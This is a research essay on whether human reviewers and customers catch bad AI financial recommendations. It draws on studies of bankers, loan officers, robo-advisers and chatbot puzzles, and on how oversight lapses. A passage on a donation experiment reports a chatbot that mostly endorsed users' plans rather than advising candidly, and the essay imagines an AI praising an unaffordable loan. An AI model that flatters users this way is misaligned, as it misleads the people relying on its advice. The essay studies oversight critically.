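A ban on exit charges after the first two years would have solved the problem. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, provided they specify how software should evaluate them. Software can easily check the size and date of an exit charge, but somebody has to turn "right for me" into conditions like these before software can check a mortgage against it. A borrower who knew to ban the charge would probably have spotted it on an approval screen too. The agent could help by asking about plans to move while it drafts the limits, although it could just as easily ask before requesting approval.

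Caps are much better at containing simple errors. An agent that can spend at most £500 can't send £5,000 to the wrong account, even if nobody is paying attention. A cap reduces the loss from a mistake (L), whereas a good reviewer raises the detection rate (d).

### Limits need approval too

Customers accept limits on a screen that a company designed, perhaps with suggested figures already in the boxes. Someone who would tap through a mortgage summary without reading it may do the same here. People may take more care over one important decision than over fifty small ones, or they may rush the set-up because they want to start using the product. Neither Wagman nor Mills gives evidence for either possibility.

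A mistake in the limits can also affect many transfers. Suppose an agent keeps moving money into an account that charges for withdrawals, and the customer has a 20% chance of noticing the charge each time they approve a transfer. Over five transfers, they have a 67% chance of noticing it. The real chance is probably lower, because someone who skimmed the first four screens is likely to skim the fifth. But a customer who set limits in advance may not look again unless they read the agent's activity log.

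AP2 reduces this risk by keeping each mandate narrow. An open mandate covers a single checkout, and the sample in the documentation expires after an hour. That works for buying a pair of shoes, but an agent that moved savings every month under the same rules would need a new mandate each time. This would bring back the regular approvals Wagman wants to get rid of.

Longer-lasting limits avoid those interruptions but can go out of date. Someone who tells an agent in January to invest £400 a month may lose their job in June. They can revoke the permission, but only if they remember it while dealing with the job loss. A request to approve June's payment would remind them.

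## Whether professional reviewers catch bad recommendations

A bank that wants to know whether its reviewers are a safeguard needs both their detection rate and their false rejection rate. The main studies of bankers and loan officers don't report both, but one study's published figures allow a decent estimate of both. Most of the professionals in these studies overruled the AI quite often, and their changes did harm about as often as they did good.

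### From cockpits to loan files

Concern about inattentive reviewers long predates AI financial advice. In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says they explained both automation complacency and automation bias as problems of attention. People skip their own checks most when they have many other things to think about. A pilot dealing with the radio and bad weather has little attention left for an autopilot that has worked all day. On this account, a complacent broker may be a conscientious person saving effort for the files that look difficult.

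Researchers also distinguish errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A broker who never thinks about the exit charge because the AI's summary left it out makes an error of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, applies both ideas to language models. Most of the experiments below can only detect errors of commission, because they measure whether people follow a recommendation they are given.

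Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing something close to their normal work. When studies of experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker. Experiments with bankers therefore deserve more weight than those with people who are paid by the task and want to finish quickly.

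### Professionals who followed both AIs equally

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants they judged came from a group of 528 members of the public who had done two tasks earlier in 2023. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and decided how much to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent,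 Germans.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. A third chose without AI, a third saw grades from a fair AI, and a third saw grades from a generic one. Bankers earned the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had repaid, so good choices earned them more. The researchers told the generic group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so participants didn't have to detect the bias themselves.

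The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time.

Agreeing with the AI 55% of the time is much closer to chance than to blind acceptance. With two applicants to choose from, someone who tossed a coin would agree with the AI half the time. A person who copied the AI in one case out of ten and tossed a coin in the other nine would reach 55%. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This aversion cost most participants money, since they would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. The groups with an AI earned no more than the group without one.

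The professionals went against the AI nearly half the time, but they did so as readily when it was fair as when it was discriminatory. Reviewer A in the invented mortgage batch was just as indiscriminate but went against the AI far less often.

Even this weak influence changed whom professionals chose. Working alone, they tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI. When they used the generic AI, they favoured men instead, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged.

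Before the experiment, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and those preferences affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. The fair AI did not reduce their bias over nationality. So even if a lender removed a bias from its model, reviewers could reintroduce some of it at the approval step.

The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That seems right for discrimination, but it applies only partly to unsuitable financial products. The generic AI discriminated, but it was more accurate than the other AI at predicting which borrowers would repay (92% against 84.5% in the researchers' checks). A banker who earned money from repayments therefore had a selfish reason to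 follow it. A broker looking at an unsuitable mortgage has less of a conflict, unless it pays a higher commission.

The task was also artificial. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and a row of plus and minus signs from the AI, with a few euros at stake. They could not check payslips or call the client. The data are from the summer of 2023, and the AI was a simple prediction model that could not explain its recommendations in words or answer questions.

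Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also complained about a lack of feedback on whether they or the AI had been right. Mortgage brokers often lack this feedback too. If a client moves house after two years, pays the £7,500 charge and never complains, the broker will go on thinking the recommendation was good.

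### Bankers with the final say

A second experiment came closer to a real approval step. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24 whose outcomes the researchers knew. The bankers saw seven facts about each loan, including the borrower's income, job and reason for borrowing. They rated the risk of default and said whether a typical customer should invest. Then they saw the risk rating from an AI trained on about a million past loans, and gave their final advice. The researchers picked two of each banker's answers at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

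The bankers' advice matched the AI's in just under 60% of cases before they saw its rating and in 70% afterwards. They still disagreed with the AI in 30% of cases, but this did little to improve the advice. Their final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

Yang and colleagues don't give a detection rate, but one can be estimated. Suppose the AI was right about 70 loans in every 100, which is close to its score on other loans. The bankers departed from its advice on 30 of the 100. The advice was either to invest or not, so each departure either fixed an error or created one. The bankers got three fewer loans right than the AI, so they must have fixed about 13.5 of its 30 errors and created about 16.5 new ones.

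- The detection rate is 13.5 out of 30 wrong recommendations, or 45%.
- The false rejection rate is 16.5 out of 70 right recommendations, or about 24%.

If the three-point drop was pure chance and the bankers really made no difference to accuracy, the rates would be 50% and 21%.

The bankers could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They rejected wrong recommendations at about twice the rate of right ones, which Reviewer A could not do. But they gained nothing from this skill, because the AI was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, so they had many more good recommendations to reject by mistake.

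A reviewer with the same skill could do harm if the AI were more accurate. If only 5% of recommendations were bad, they would reject about ten good ones for every bad one they stopped. In the batch of 1,000 mortgages, where stopping a bad one saves £5,000, the review would still save about £58,000 overall if each false rejection cost £200. If each cost £1,000, the review would lose about £122,000. Bankers would probably overrule a very accurate AI less often, but they might then miss more of its remaining errors.

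The estimate is rough. The AI may have done better or worse than 70% on these particular loans. The bankers saw its risk rating but not its investment recommendation, so they may not always have known they were overruling it. The researchers also judged the advice by whether the borrower repaid, although a sensible loan can end in default.

### What the bankers' involvement did to customers

The researchers then tested the advice on the bank's customers. In October and November 2021, they approached 137 people visiting two branches and offered each of them ten loans. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and they decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. At least one in ten participants would win the actual proceeds of one of their decisions.

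One group heard that the advice came from an AI. Another heard that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI and had the final say. A third group received the same advice as the second, but with no mention of the AI. For each loan, the researchers used the advice the bankers had given most often.

The AI's advice and the bankers' advice were each right on seven of the ten loans. At least one of them was wrong on these four:

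| Borrower and loan | Outcome | AI's advice | Bankers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, 18.25% interest, five years | Repaid | Don't invest | Don't invest |
| Care worker, 9.99%, three years | Defaulted | Invest | Invest |
| Care worker, 19.99%, three years | Repaid | Invest | Don't invest |
| Engineer, 15.99%, five years | Repaid | Don't invest | Invest |

The bankers fixed one of the AI's three errors, missed the other two, and changed one of its seven correct recommendations to a wrong one. For three of the four loans in the table, the worst outcome was a missed opportunity. Only the first care worker's loan would have cost customers the money they invested. The AI rated that loan low risk and the bankers most often rated it high risk, but most of them still advised customers to invest.

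Customers found the bankers persuasive. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave exactly the same recommendation and risk rating, customers followed the advice 79.2% of the time when told a banker was involved and 68.3% of the time when told it came from an AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences between customers and between loans, the banker's involvement raised the rate by 15.5 percentage points. Customers who heard nothing about an AI followed the bankers' advice about as often as those who did, so the increase seems to have come from the banker's involvement rather than from the combination of human and AI.

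If these customers followed the good advice more closely but not the bad, the banker protected them by helping them choose. If they also followed the bad advice more closely, the banker only made the advice more persuasive. Yang and colleagues give no separate figures for good and bad advice, and the comparison on the four identical loans can't show which happened because the advice on all four was good.

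The persuasion may have worked on bad advice too. The other six loans included all three of the bankers' mistakes. If customers had spotted those mistakes, adding the six loans should have reduced the banker's measured influence. Instead, it rose from 13.6 percentage points on the four identical loans to 15.5 on all ten.

The researchers also ran an online version in 2024, with usable data from 87 participants. Everyone received the bankers' advice, but half were told that it came from an AI alone. Those told that a banker was involved followed it about 7 percentage points more often. The gap was about 9 points on the six riskier loans, where half of the bankers' recommendations were wrong. In principle, participants could have followed only the correct recommendations more often, but they had no obvious way to tell which ones were correct.

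Participants did not think bankers were especially accurate. On average, they had guessed beforehand that a banker alone would be right 65% of the time and an AI 69%. But people who felt unsure of their own decisions were more comfortable relying on advice if a banker had been involved, and participants followed advice more often when they felt more comfortable relying on it.

This is a problem when a professional and a customer both approve the same product. A borrower who expects to move in two years may stop checking whether a five-year fixed-rate mortgage suits them once they hear that a broker has reviewed it, even though the broker doesn't know about the move.

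Persuasion can still leave customers better off if the advice is usually right. Suppose that 70% of the advice is right and customers follow good and bad advice at the same rate. If that rate rises from 68.3% to 79.2%, they make the right choice in 62% of cases instead of 57%, even though the banker has caught no bad advice. If the advice were wrong more often than right, following it more often would hurt them.

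Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were about 45% higher for customers who heard that a banker had worked with the AI than for those who heard about an AI alone. This figure comes from a calculation on logarithms, in which losing an entire €100 counts very heavily, so it doesn't mean 45% more euros. The average payoff per loan across all three groups fell from about €115 to €111 after customers received advice, though the results also varied less.

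Under the study's payoff rule, a customer who followed the bankers on all ten loans would have ended up with about €1,112, compared with about €1,075 for following the AI and about €1,116 for investing in every loan without advice. Luck plays a large part in these totals because there were only ten loans, three of which defaulted. Still, they give little support to the idea that customers needed more persuading to follow advice.

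### Loan officers who override credit models

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied real lending decisions using the records of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

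On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, compared with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases, and the gap in either direction was often large.

The 52% is not a detection rate, because the data cover only loans that the officers approved. They leave out every bad loan that the AI recommended and an officer turned down, and those are the cases in which the officer would have been a safeguard. The company also had a purpose other than catching bad loans when it brought back human judgement in 2023. After Chinese regulators capped interest rates, its AI was rejecting so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The AI had recommended denying 61% of the loans that the officers approved.

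The study is more useful for showing when officers do well or badly. They added more value when their notes recorded things the AI might have missed, such as help from the borrower's family or the explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse late on Fridays, when they might have had weekly targets to meet, and in the half hour before dinner. They did especially badly on complicated applications. Complexity and tiredness together explained far more of the variation in results than either incentives or the officers' extra information.

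These are correlations, and an officer may write more about a borrower who already looks promising. But they fit the attention-based explanation of complacency quite well. They also suggest that a detection rate measured on a quiet Tuesday morning may not hold on a Friday evening.

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), a study of 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit and rely on a machine-generated score to decide how much credit to allow. The researchers gave a random half of these lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line, and told them to use it to add their own expertise and private information. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it.

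The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Lenders sometimes had a relationship with these customers. One lender's file recorded a customer's promise, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys". For companies with more public information, the slider had no detectable effect on payments.

It made things worse where several lenders competed for the same customer. Costello and colleagues suggest that these lenders may have knowingly taken on more risk to win business, since their sales orders also grew faster. That is a reasonable choice for a supplier, but the same motive could lead an adviser who earns commission to approve recommendations that the client would not want.

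Lenders without the slider could also depart from the score and often did, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It was short, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare. Lenders made much larger upward adjustments than downward ones and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from spotting good customers the model had undervalued, which is a different skill from stopping bad loans.

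Still, the result supports the argument that a human helps most by knowing something the AI was never given. A broker who has known a family for ten years is well placed to have such knowledge. A back-office reviewer who sees only the AI's own file is more like a lender assessing a company with plenty of public information, where the slider added nothing.

### Which cases reach a reviewer

A randomised experiment in car lending casts doubt on firms' frequent plan to automate the easy cases and give people the hard ones. In *Rise of the Machines*, loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse than the algorithm on risky and complex ones. The experiment compared people with the algorithm instead of having them review its work,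 so reviewers who can see the algorithm's answer might do better.

For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts about consumer loans of up to about €1 million at German banks. The banks' software gives each application a green, yellow or red light. Front-desk staff should generally approve green applications and reject red ones. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who can consider other criteria and decide largely independently of the software. The interviewees described systems that follow fixed rules and don't use machine learning, although some of the staff who use them call them AI.

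Sending analysts only the loans that the software marks yellow, its rating for unclear cases, saves their time. But the software can also mark a bad loan green, and that loan goes to an adviser who is instructed to approve it unless there is a reason not to. A bank with excellent analysts could therefore still miss most of its bad approvals, because the analysts never see them.

Most of the overrides that bank staff described helped suitable customers who would otherwise have been turned away. One applicant had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would comfortably cover the gap, but the software registered him as having no income. In another case, an employee arranged a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. These are good examples of human judgement, but they provide little evidence of how often staff stop a loan that the software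 has approved.

Experience can mislead people as well. One adviser complained that colleagues had turned down a business that looked fine, only because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. Züger and colleagues did not count how often overrides helped or harmed, so their interviews don't show what share of bad recommendations German lenders catch or what share of good ones they wrongly reject.

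### Newer tests and language models

None of these lending studies had a professional check a recommendation written by a modern language model. Recent research on automation bias in other fields gives some idea of what might happen, though much of it also uses simpler AI.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with the AI, they changed their answer to agree with it only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 38, so like the German bankers, they lost slightly more than they gained.

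In the paper, experts abandoned a right answer after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, an automation bias rate of about 7%. That rate probably makes the experts look more resistant than they were, because the 560 includes cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, and this kind of switch was impossible in those. If, for example, the AI gave wrong advice to an expert with a right answer in 140 cases, the experts gave way in 27% of them. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it did make the experts' errors larger.

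*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. An underwriter who can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to justify a rejection has a similar reason to approve a doubtful case.

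These habits can probably change. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

Language models could make checking harder or easier. Unlike a credit score, a language model's recommendation can come with three fluent paragraphs on why a five-year fix is ideal for this client. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* suggests that such explanations make the output seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well but learned the least about it. A broker who reads a clear explanation may likewise feel that they have checked the case.

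But an explanation also contains claims a reviewer can check. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. If the AI writes that the five-year fix suits the client "because they plan to stay in the property", a broker who has heard that the client plans to move can see within seconds that the recommendation is wrong.

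## Whether customers reject bad proposals from automated advisers

Customers usually know less than a broker about exit charges but more about their own plans. Watching what they do with their own money is the best way to find out whether what they know helps them reject bad recommendations. The closest evidence comes from robo-advisers, automated services that propose or manage an investment portfolio. Many trade without asking once a customer has signed up, but economists have studied two, in France and India, that proposed trades and waited for consent.

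### Two screens that waited for consent

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) examines a service that a large French asset manager added to its employee savings plans in August 2017. Workers in these plans get part of their pay as money to invest in a menu of funds, and they normally can't withdraw it for five years or until they retire.

The service asked employees about their age, investment horizon, knowledge of finance and attitude to risk. It then showed the proposed portfolio beside the current one, both by broad type of investment and fund by fund. If the employee accepted, the service made the trades. If the portfolio later drifted too far from its target, the service emailed the employee, but it made no further trades unless the employee logged in and approved them.

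In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (2018), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi examined Portfolio Optimizer, a tool that a brokerage in India offered its clients. The tool loaded the shares a client already owned and used three years of daily prices to look for the mix with the best expected return for its risk. Clients could let it add up to 15 other widely traded shares. A chart compared the risk and return of the current and proposed portfolios, and one click placed all the trades. Clients could set their own level of risk or return but did so in fewer than 5% of cases.

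Both screens compared the proposal with what the customer already had, which is more helpful than a price and a total.

### How many people accepted

By November 2018, the French service had reached companies with 646,884 employees in the plans. Of these, 189,918 signed an agreement to start the process and 14,635 subscribed, or about 8% of those who started. Some of the other 92% may have given up during the questionnaire rather than rejected a proposal. Because the service charged a fee, people could also like the proposed portfolio but decline to subscribe, or copy it by hand for free.

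Before the service launched, subscribers had an average of about €14,000 in their accounts, compared with €21,000 for people who started the process but dropped out. Women made up 28% of subscribers, 36% of dropouts and 42% of those who never started. Subscribers and dropouts both held only about 16% of their savings in shares.

In *Robo-Advising for Small Investors* (2021), an earlier paper on the same service, Bianchi and Brière found that people were more likely to accept a proposal the further it was from their current portfolio, especially if it was riskier. That may have been sensible, since more than half of the portfolios contained no share funds, and customers have little reason to pay for a service that proposes no changes. But it is a bad sign for the approval step, because a proposal based on a misunderstanding of the customer could also be very different from their current portfolio.

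The Indian clients who used the tool were more active investors than those who didn't. They logged in an average of 658 times in about 22 months, nearly once a day, compared with 433 times for non-users. They also traded more and had more money with the broker. Most users were men, and their average age was 46, but non-users were similar in both respects.

One rough way to tell how many clients carried out the trades is to check whether they owned shares in a different number of companies a month later. Clients who had held shares in only one or two companies had the most to gain from spreading their money. About 38% of them now held more, 5% held fewer and 57% held the same number. Some of the 57% may have accepted a proposal that only changed the amounts, and some of the 38% may have bought new shares for unrelated reasons. Still, many clients probably looked at the chart and left their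 portfolio alone, and the median user tried the tool once.

### Ignored alerts

The French alerts provide better evidence on approval, because they went to people who had already accepted the service and its target portfolio. On average, subscribers made some change to their portfolio after 44% of alerts. When they changed their portfolios, whether or not after an alert, they did what the service suggested about 85% of the time. If that share also holds for alerts, then:

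- about 37% of alerts led to the proposed trades
- about 7% led to different trades
- 56% led to no trades.

People who logged in and acted mostly accepted the proposal, and most of the "rejections" came from subscribers who did nothing. Some may have read the email and decided against trading, but others probably never opened it. Someone who ignores every alert rejects all the good proposals along with the bad ones, and so is no more discerning than someone who approves everything.

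Subscribers responded to 22.5% of alerts in the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. After share prices fall, getting back to their target allocation usually means buying more shares, which is uncomfortable. In Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi says disciplined rebalancing matters most at these times.

Even so, ignoring alerts cost very little. Bianchi and Brière found that subscribers had earned an average total return of 12.61% by June 2021, and would have earned 12.85% if the service had made every trade automatically. The paper gives two estimates of the yearly cost, 0.025 and 0.054 percentage points, or about €9 and €19 on an average account of about €35,000.

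The cost was probably small because the proposed changes were small. When an alert went out, the proportion of the portfolio held in shares was on average only about 6 percentage points from its target. A wrong decision about a five-year mortgage would matter far more.

Subscribers' results also varied widely around the averages. The 1% who lost most by keeping control would have earned at least 4.1 percentage points more a year with automatic trading. The 1% who gained most did at least 8.7 points better than the automatic version. Some of those who gained may have had good reasons to ignore the service, but over less than four years, luck could explain much of their advantage.

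By the formula, the net benefit of the approval step in France was therefore slightly negative, even before counting anyone's time. The formula leaves out what people may learn by approving their own trades, which Bianchi and Brière think is a strong reason to keep asking them. Subscribers paid more attention to their savings, logging in about 0.3 times more a month, compared with an average of once. Bianchi accepts that nobody yet knows whether this makes them better investors in the long run.

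### What it costs to turn down a good portfolio

Rejecting every proposal protects a customer only if their current investments are reasonable, and often they aren't. Rossi and Utkus studied people who had managed their own investments before joining a large US robo-adviser (*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, 2024). The service moved them into index funds, which track a whole market cheaply. Their fees fell, they held less of their money in their home country, and they earned more for the risk they took. In an earlier version of the research, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), most of the improvement came from lower risk.

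Utkus worked at Vanguard, a company known for index funds, but other evidence also supports low-cost, varied investments. D'Acunto and colleagues found that clients in India who held shares in only one or two companies roughly doubled that number, on average, after using the tool. Their portfolios became much less volatile, and clients who had started with few holdings also earned better returns compared with the market. These clients might have been about to change their portfolios anyway, so the researchers looked at days when the broker's staff phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who used it during the call with clients who hadn't picked up, and that comparison gave similar results.

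Clients who already held shares in more than ten companies had less to gain. After using the tool, they traded more and paid more in fees, but their average returns did not improve. Some of them would have done better to ignore the proposal.

The tool used three years of prices, which may be too short a history for reliable estimates, and its method probably favoured shares that had recently done well. Clients could look up how the calculation worked, but a chart placing the proposed portfolio in a better position than their own would not have shown them these weaknesses.

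In France, subscribers' annual returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points compared with those of people who started the process but did not subscribe. Bianchi and Brière calculate that this would add about €19,000 to an average account over 17 years. If so, many people made an expensive mistake by declining the service.

But the estimate seems high. Subscribers moved only about 3% more of their portfolios into shares. If shares earned 6 percentage points a year more than the rest of the portfolio, this would add less than 0.2 percentage points to their annual return. Bianchi and Brière attribute nearly half of the gain to better rebalancing, but some of the gain may reflect differences between people who subscribed and people who didn't. Brière also works for Amundi, whose employee savings accounts supplied the data. And a higher return from taking more risk isn't a gain for someone who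 can't afford a loss.

Proposals that improve portfolios on average can still be wrong for a particular person. Someone who needs their savings for a house deposit next spring should probably turn down a portfolio full of shares, even if it is much better than the shares in a single company they own now. The French and Indian studies can't show whether such customers reject these proposals, because their data don't separate suitable proposals from unsuitable ones.

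### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this problem by planting mistakes, though in puzzles rather than financial advice. Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven questions that had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

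Most participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o while answering the questions. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on a little over half of the questions. The table shows how often they followed its answer.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
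|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They were about 12 percentage points more confident than people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

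Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73% of the time. The figures don't measure how hard they thought before doing so. Some may have tried to check the explanation and found it convincing, in which case telling them to pay more attention might not have helped.

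In the first experiment, people rejected about 20% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. If customers did the same with the hypothetical batch of 1,000 mortgages, they would reject about 10 of the 50 unsuitable ones and about 69 of the 950 suitable ones. The approval step would save about £27,000 overall if each rejection of a suitable mortgage cost £200, and lose about £29,000 if each cost £1,000.

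Customers might do better than this with a mortgage because they have more at stake. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for the group without the bonus and feedback. A borrower has thousands of pounds at stake, but may not find out about a bad choice for years. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

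People can also check these puzzles with simple arithmetic. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. To spot an unsuitable mortgage, a borrower has to notice the exit charge and connect it with their plans. Someone who doesn't check the arithmetic may not do that either, although a borrower who is looking at houses in another city has a clue that the puzzles don't offer.

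The time limit is relevant to approval on a phone. With 30 seconds per question, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, perhaps partly because some ran out of time. The difference between the timed and untimed groups was small enough to be due to chance, but the timed group showed no sign of telling good answers from bad.

The chatbot was also wrong far more often than a good financial tool should be, and by late 2026 GPT-4o was an old model. Better models make fewer bad recommendations, but that does not lower the share of bad recommendations that people accept. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so people might catch a smaller share of its mistakes as AI improves and earns more trust.

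Puzzles also force people either to follow an answer or to reject it, whereas people choosing a portfolio can compromise. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Korean savers who changed their plans typically moved about halfway towards the AI's recommendation.

### Advice about a donation

Another experiment could be read as showing that people are harder to sway. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, analysed data from 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a person, and a third received no advice.

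Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This doesn't show that people can resist bad advice from an AI they like, because the AI mostly endorsed what they already planned to do. It did so in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged a participant's plan. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. It seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was advising.

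A donation resembles a financial product in some ways. Real money was at stake, participants had to make trade-offs, and reasonable people could choose differently. The closest financial equivalent is probably a question about preferences, such as how much risk to take with a pension. Someone who has thought about that for years may not be persuaded by a polite, well-informed chatbot.

A customer choosing a mortgage or an insurance policy may not understand the exit charge or the exclusions, and is asking the AI because they don't know the answer. The donation, by contrast, had no hidden terms, participants didn't need an expert to tell them whether they wanted to give, and nobody could lose money they already had. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are closer to choosing a financial product, since some of the AI's answers were wrong and people often failed to notice.

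The AI's tendency to agree with customers could be a separate problem for financial advice. Suppose a couple who can afford to borrow £240,000 tell a chatbot that they plan to borrow £300,000. If it praises the plan and prepares the application, they will be approving their own mistake. They have little reason to reject a proposal that matches what they asked for, and the AI's support may make them more confident in it. The bank customers in Germany followed advice more often when they heard that a banker was involved, but that banker might at least have disagreed with the AI.

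### What people say they would allow

In the survey for the Mills Review, only 30% of UK adults said they would use an AI that asks permission before each action, and fewer said they would let an AI act by itself.

People were most interested in handing over decisions that felt complex or high-stakes, particularly about debt, pensions and investments. That makes sense, since only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. But customers may find a pension proposal especially hard to judge, and a mistake about a pension can cost much more than one about a savings account.

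Mills also found limited awareness that people who take financial advice from general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT lack the usual formal routes to redress if it goes wrong. Someone who believes an ombudsman could order compensation has less reason to check the advice carefully. They might reasonably accept the same risk with a regulated adviser.

The review classed 7% of adults as over-reliant on AI, but this figure doesn't measure how many would approve a bad recommendation. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed most of the wrong answers they received, and many of them probably wouldn't have described themselves as over-reliant. People may also be more careful with their savings than with a puzzle, or less careful at the end of a long application than in a survey.

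People in the donation experiment found the AI much more convincing but gave about the same amount, so what they said about it was a poor guide to what they did. In France, nearly 190,000 people were interested enough to sign an agreement, but only about one in 13 subscribed. People who say in a survey that they want to approve every action may still approve a £250,000 mortgage without reading the summary.

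## How the first option presented shapes the final choice

A customer can change an AI's proposal before approving it and still end up too close to it. For example, a borrower might only slightly reduce a proposed loan that is far too big. An experiment with pension savers in South Korea measured how much AI advice changes the choices of people who neither fully accept nor reject it.

### One pension, two AI portfolios

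In the Korean experiment, Choi and colleagues asked 400 employees aged 35 to 55 to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. All the employees had workplace pensions in which they chose the investments and bore the risk. A table listed each product's returns over periods from three months to three years, its risk grade and how much its returns varied.

Participants first chose a portfolio on their own. Then they saw the table again, with added columns showing their own choice and a portfolio from an AI, and entered a final allocation. They could keep their original portfolio, copy the AI's or enter a different one. They earned a bonus of up to 30,000 won, a little over $20, based on a simulation of how their final portfolio might grow until they turned 60.

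Each participant saw one of two AI portfolios, assigned at random. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was aggressive, with 60% of the money in the five riskiest products, including 30% in one of them. GPT-4o's was conservative, with 20% in those five. Both models received the same table and no information about the participants. Participants were told only that an AI had made the recommendation.

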